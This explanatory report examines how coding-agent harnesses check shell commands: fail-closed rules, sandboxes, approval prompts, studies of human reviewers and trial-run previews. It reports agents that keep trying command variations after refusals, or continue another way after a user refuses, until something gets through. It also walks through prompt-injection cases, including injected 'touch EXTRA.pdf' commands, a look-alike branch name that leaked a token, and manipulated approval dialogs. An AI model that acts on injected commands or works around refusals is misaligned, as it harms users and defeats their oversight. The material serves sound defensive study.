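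A trial run avoids the problem of unexpanded text because the shell has already expanded the command by the time the approver decides. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and the cost per task rose only from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents. A trial run is less informative when the command acts on other machines, because an isolated environment cannot reproduce what they would do.

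### When the check cannot decide

Every check sometimes fails to produce an answer. The parser may be unable to parse the command, or the model may return something other than a verdict. A check *fails closed* if the harness then blocks the command, and *fails open* if it lets the command run.

CARE denies a command if it contains high-risk words and CARE cannot parse it, or if the model's reply is unreadable. The parsing rule would not block `gzip Anna's notes.pdf`, which does not parse but contains no high-risk words. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, tested a model as the only check and let the command run if the model's reply was unreadable.

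*Reject shell substitutions in terminal tool commands*, a change to the Zed editor's code, makes Zed refuse commands containing variables such as `$FOO` whenever a user's text patterns apply to them, because a pattern cannot match a value that the shell has not inserted yet. This closes a gap, but it may also block `gzip "$file3"`, one of the safer ways for a model to handle an awkward file name.

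Failing closed can wrongly block many actions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's judge with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Missed actions fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrongly blocked actions on another set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. Comparisons of judges need to count missing verdicts separately, because otherwise a judge that never answers will seem the safest.

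Failing closed is still the right default for shell commands. An agent can usually recover from a blocked command with one more attempt, but some commands cannot be undone. The exception is an unattended task in which the agent can't tell one refusal from another, so it keeps trying variations until one gets through or the harness ends the session. A limit on refusals, like the one in auto mode, prevents this.

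### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

Every check measured here misses some harmful commands, so the harness also needs to limit what a command can do when it runs. A sandbox can do this without interpreting the command's text, because the operating system enforces the limits on whatever runs after the shell has expanded the command.

By default, commands from the agent in the code editor Cursor can read and write files in the project and in temporary folders, but cannot use the network. Cursor's *Run Modes* also lists protected files inside the project, including git's configuration and the scripts that git runs automatically. Protecting these files prevents an injected command from adding code there that would run later.

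Cursor's Auto-review mode combines the sandbox with a model as judge. Commands that can work within the sandbox's limits run there. The judge reviews commands that need more access. It also reviews commands that failed in the sandbox and that the agent wants to rerun outside it. The judge therefore makes fewer decisions, and its mistakes matter only for commands that need the extra access.

A sandbox of this kind would not prevent any of the test cases. The stray `EXTRA.pdf` would still appear in cases A and D, and gzip would still decompress files in case C, because the agent must be able to write in its working folder. If the injected command were `rm -rf /`, the user could lose the project but not the rest of the computer. Recent backups or a version history stored elsewhere would protect against much of the remaining damage.

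Stricter limits prevent more damage but also block more legitimate work, such as installing a package, which needs network access. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* nevertheless recommends that users keep running auto mode in isolated environments.

Credentials need their own limits because a stolen password or token works from outside the sandbox. The Codex attack exposed a GitHub token because the container held it in plain text. In cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic, GitHub credentials stay encrypted on its servers and never enter the virtual machine where the commands run, so a command cannot copy them.

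An injected command may still be able to use the session's access, for example to push a change to a repository. The developer can limit that access to one repository and to the length of the session, and can make it read-only if the task only needs reading.

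## Showing the full command to a person

If neither a rule nor a program settles whether a command may run, the harness can show an approval prompt, a dialog where the user allows or refuses the command before it runs. This works only if the dialog shows exactly what will run, the user can tell what the command will do, and the user is still paying attention.

### Showing exactly what will run

A harness can show the command itself or a summary such as "Compress the meeting notes". The summary is easier to read, but it often comes from the same model that wrote the command. In case D, that model has already followed the attacker's instruction, so its summary may repeat the attacker's explanation of the command's purpose.

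The prompt can still show a summary next to the exact command. An advisory in OSV describes how the agent OpenClaw fixed a mismatch between the text in its prompts and the command it ran. OpenClaw now ties each approval to the exact argument list and treats the more readable text as a secondary preview. According to its documentation, OpenClaw also ties the approval to the current folder and the environment variables. This matters because `gzip *` compresses different files in a different folder, and an environment variable can change which program `gzip` starts.

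Even the exact text of a command can mislead someone reading it on a screen. Some Unicode characters take up no space, and some Cyrillic letters look the same as Latin ones. The malicious Codex branch name showed up as `main` because its author had padded it with look-alike spaces. Terminals also treat some control characters as instructions about the display.

If the dialog cuts off a long command, the user can't see everything they are approving. A proposal for the Model Context Protocol would require programs that offer one-click installation of local tool servers to show a warning and the exact command, "without truncation" and with all its arguments. But a user who has to scroll through forty lines may not read them all. A harness could reject commands over a set length and ask the model to split them into steps.

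Researchers manipulated the approval dialogs of coding assistants so that a dangerous command looked harmless, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*. Anthropic classified the reports as informational, and Microsoft said the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a vulnerability.

Scripts are harder, because even the exact command can reveal almost nothing about what will run. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds a project. What `make clean` deletes depends on a file called the Makefile. The user would see the same prompt in a project where it removes only old build products and in one where it removes the source code and its history. A harness could show the script as well as the command, but scripts call other scripts, and some programs are compiled and can't be read. Where it can, OpenClaw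 ties an approval to a snapshot of the script file, which guards against later changes to the file but doesn't show the user what is in it.

### Telling what a command does

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

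One of their examples comes from Codex. A user asks it to replace the word "hello" in one file. For this one-word change, the approval prompt shows a one-line script that checks whether the file exists, prepares an error message, makes the replacement and then searches the file to confirm it. The prompt also offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who accepts this offer also approves future `sed -i` edits.

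Claude Code can explain a command before the user decides. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E on supported prompts brings up an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. The handbook also lists five questions to ask before approving a command one did not write:

- Which files, account or computer does it touch?
- Does it name its target, or rely on a broad wildcard?
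- Can the user reverse it?
- Could it print a password or key?
- Could a read-only command get the same information first?

These are good questions, but the user often cannot answer them from the command alone. For `gzip *` they would need to know what is in the folder, and for `make clean` they would need to read the Makefile. An explanation written from the command's text lacks the same information.

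### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

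The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
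| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they added almost nothing to it. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers also got worse at detecting dangerous commands as the sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains the decline, but not why the early rate was already so low.

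Claude Code's users seem to show the same habit in ordinary use. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% is hard to interpret by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The contrast with plans is better evidence of the habit, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as disliking the approach.

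Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

The study has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and less idea of which commands were normal. People who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, though, which would work in the other direction. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it did not publish how many harmless commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Chance is a minor concern because, with so many testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is only about two percentage points either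 way.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users may choose their mode based on the kind of work they do.

### Better results with everyday actions

People did much better in an experiment that Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of those seven, while still allowing 94.1% of the actions the task required.

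Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so nobody had to interpret a shell command. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of routine ones. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that people don't approve everything automatically.

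Participants were much less suspicious of actions that seemed helpful. Thirty of the 34 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People would probably approve an injected command more often if it looked like a sensible extra step than if it looked alarming.

A laboratory study of code review suggests that a scare improves attention only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

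Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a task where the checks failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and judging code is different from judging a command. Still, a reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless commands is in a similar position to someone whose last task went fine.

### What developers say about their own approvals

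Two studies from the autumn of 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. In October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reported on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
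| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time, which fits the decline in Anthropic's test. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another pointed out that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time.

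The share who say they read carefully is much higher than Anthropic's 13.6% would suggest. People may overstate how carefully they read, and even a careful reader can miss what is wrong with a command.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. More than half would never let an agent use `sudo`, which runs a command with full control of the machine. These habits help with an injected `rm -rf /`, but they help less with case C because `gzip -d` does not look like a request to delete or change anything.

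The second study, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026), surveyed 203 developers on how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Overall, 64% did so for at least one type.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code were not clearly more careful about its commands. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives them something concrete to check before they approve.

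Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with training, though it does not show that awareness makes people careless.

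Both surveys support Anthropic's general finding that many approvals involve little scrutiny, but they can't confirm the 13.6% figure because they rely on self-reports and did not test anyone with a dangerous command. Approving an action without close review is also often reasonable, such as when a command only prints today's date.

### Improving the prompt

The harness can make hidden characters visible by printing a newline as `\n` and a zero-width space as its code, `<U+200B>`. Flagging words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters is better than flagging every character outside the English alphabet, which would show people with Russian file names a warning on every file.

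It can also show the argument list item by item. These two commands look almost the same in a plain prompt:

```
gzip 'minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf'
gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf
```

As a list, the first has one program with one argument, and the second has two programs with one argument each. The list is exact if the harness starts the programs from it without a shell. If a shell parses the text again, the list is only a prediction and could be wrong in the same ways as any other check on unexpanded text.

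Marking outside content in a command would help the user see where it came from. The harness can compare the command with the file names and documents that the model has read, and highlight any matches. This matching still makes mistakes, but they matter less in a prompt to the user because highlighting does not change the command.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether the user can undo an action, and how. Deleting a file is much less risky if a backup exists. They warn harness developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry.

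A refusal also needs to specify what the user is refusing. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether this respected the refusal. The prompt could let users refuse either the command or the whole approach. For example, a user might object only to the agent running `touch`, or to it creating any new files.

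### Showing effects from a trial run

The most informative addition to the full command is a report of its effects in a trial run. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system called Caper that gives the approver such a report. Caper takes a snapshot before the run, then lists changed files, attempted network connections and any reading of credentials. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result, so the command runs only once. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was refused.

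The approver in these tests was a language model and not a person. One benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks with legitimate requests that can easily lead to harm. The other hides a harmful action inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool:

| | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-tool tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
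|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A further comparison suggests that the trial run matters. When the approver saw only the command, 44.1% of the hidden-tool tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. Adding the effects report cut these figures to 1.0% and 0%. Giving the approver the full conversation instead of the report reduced harm to 17.6% but raised the share of safe twins blocked to 61.8%.

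*Shall We Approve?* also tried having a model predict the effects from the command and the files it refers to. This reduced harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A prediction can make the approver suspect a command without establishing whether it is harmful, so explaining the command's text is no substitute for a trial run.

People might benefit from the same reports. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, about as long as a short paragraph, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. In one case the user asks for a database migration, and the report shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. A person could find that worrying without understanding the migration script. But nobody has shown that such previews improve people's decisions. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future studies, and their finding about diffs supports it only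 indirectly.

A trial run in a sandbox misses effects on other machines. It can also fail if a program detects the sandbox and delays its harmful actions. *Shall We Approve?* did not test attackers who adapt to the system in this way.

Another option is to let the agent work and show the user the combined changes at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back all changes until the user accepts them. It still prompts the user before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a login key, because nobody can undo a leak. The prompt names the file, which the user can judge more easily than a build command that happens to read it.

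On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% and needed fewer decisions from the user. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed, so it can undo mistakes itself. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents undid the damage in 8 and left the other 3 for the user to catch. They did worse in the larger test in *Shall We Approve?*, where 35.3% of the hidden-tool tasks still ended in harm because the agent often failed to undo the damage. The user's final review therefore remains important, and the user has to read one long list carefully instead of answering many short prompts.

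### The four files in two prompts

A plain prompt shows only the command and asks whether to run it. The improved prompt here adds the argument list, matches with outside content and the effects of a trial run:

| Case | Plain prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | `gzip minutes; touch EXTRA.pdf` | Two programs: `gzip` with `minutes`, and `touch` with `EXTRA.pdf`. Everything after `gzip` matches one file name. Effects: compresses nothing, creates `EXTRA.pdf`. |
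| B | `gzip Anna's notes.pdf` | No prompt. The harness finds the unclosed quotation and returns the error to the model. |
| C | `gzip -d` | One program: `gzip` with `-d`. The argument begins with a dash and matches a file name. Effects: changes no files. |
| D | `touch EXTRA.pdf` | One program: `touch` with `EXTRA.pdf`. The same words appear in `agenda.txt`. Effects: creates an empty file. |

In case A, the plain prompt contains all the necessary information, but the user has to notice a semicolon. The improved prompt shows a second program, a suspicious match and a compression command that compresses nothing, any of which could be enough to alert the user.

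Case B is harmless, but with the plain prompt the user has to review a command that is bound to fail. Once the model has corrected the quoting, the improved prompt shows one program with a single argument, `Anna's notes.pdf`.

The plain prompt for case C could mislead a user who knows gzip, since `-d` is a valid option. The trial run shows that the command does not do what the user wanted. If the agent writes `gzip *` instead, the trial run matters more, because it lists any `.gz` files that the command would unpack.

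In case D the command is valid and is wrong only because it isn't what the user intended. The match with `agenda.txt` disappears if the model acts on a rephrased request, but the trial run still shows an extra file. The user may or may not refuse it, since an empty file looks harmless.

The number of prompts also matters. If an agent asks about each file separately, a folder of sixty files produces sixty prompts, which is more than the number at which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. The agent could instead show one prompt that lists all sixty files, with the few unusual names at the top.

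### The case for asking the user

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people have to remain part of these decisions because only the user knows what they wanted. A request such as "fix this bug" omits most of the information needed to judge a particular command, and no model, however capable, can supply it. Injected text that misleads the agent may also mislead a model acting as judge, whereas a user who approves an action states their intention directly.

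They also cite industry practice. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This part of the argument is now dated, since Anthropic started making auto mode the default in August.

Wang and colleagues call current human participation "broken" and say that a single request to reorganise some code can trigger dozens of approval prompts. They propose asking less often and more clearly, as browser makers did with warnings about unsafe websites. Early warnings were so frequent and confusing that most people ignored them, and simpler wording, fewer warnings and safer defaults helped a great deal. They also cite RTBAS, a research system that asks the user only about risky actions. In its tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness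 by only 2%.

The argument about intention is strong, but it does not require a prompt for every command. When Yang and colleagues added the user's limits to the original request, automatic judges missed far fewer out-of-scope actions. Users can often say what they want once, at the start, when they are already thinking about it, and a prompt is most useful for what they could not have foreseen.

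There is less evidence that people consider rare prompts carefully. The rejection of 39% of plans suggests that people engage with decisions that seem to matter, and developers say they check deletions and privileged commands more carefully. But Yan also tested a version in which a model approved eight harmless actions and participants decided on the other ten. They refused 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. In a third version, participants wrote their own rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted.

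Yan's sessions were too short for much fatigue to build up, so they are a weak test of whether fewer prompts would help a developer over a full day. Anthropic's figures suggest they might, since detection was more than three times as high early in a session as after 50 prompts. But a 17% detection rate is far too low for a prompt to be the only protection against a dangerous command. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.
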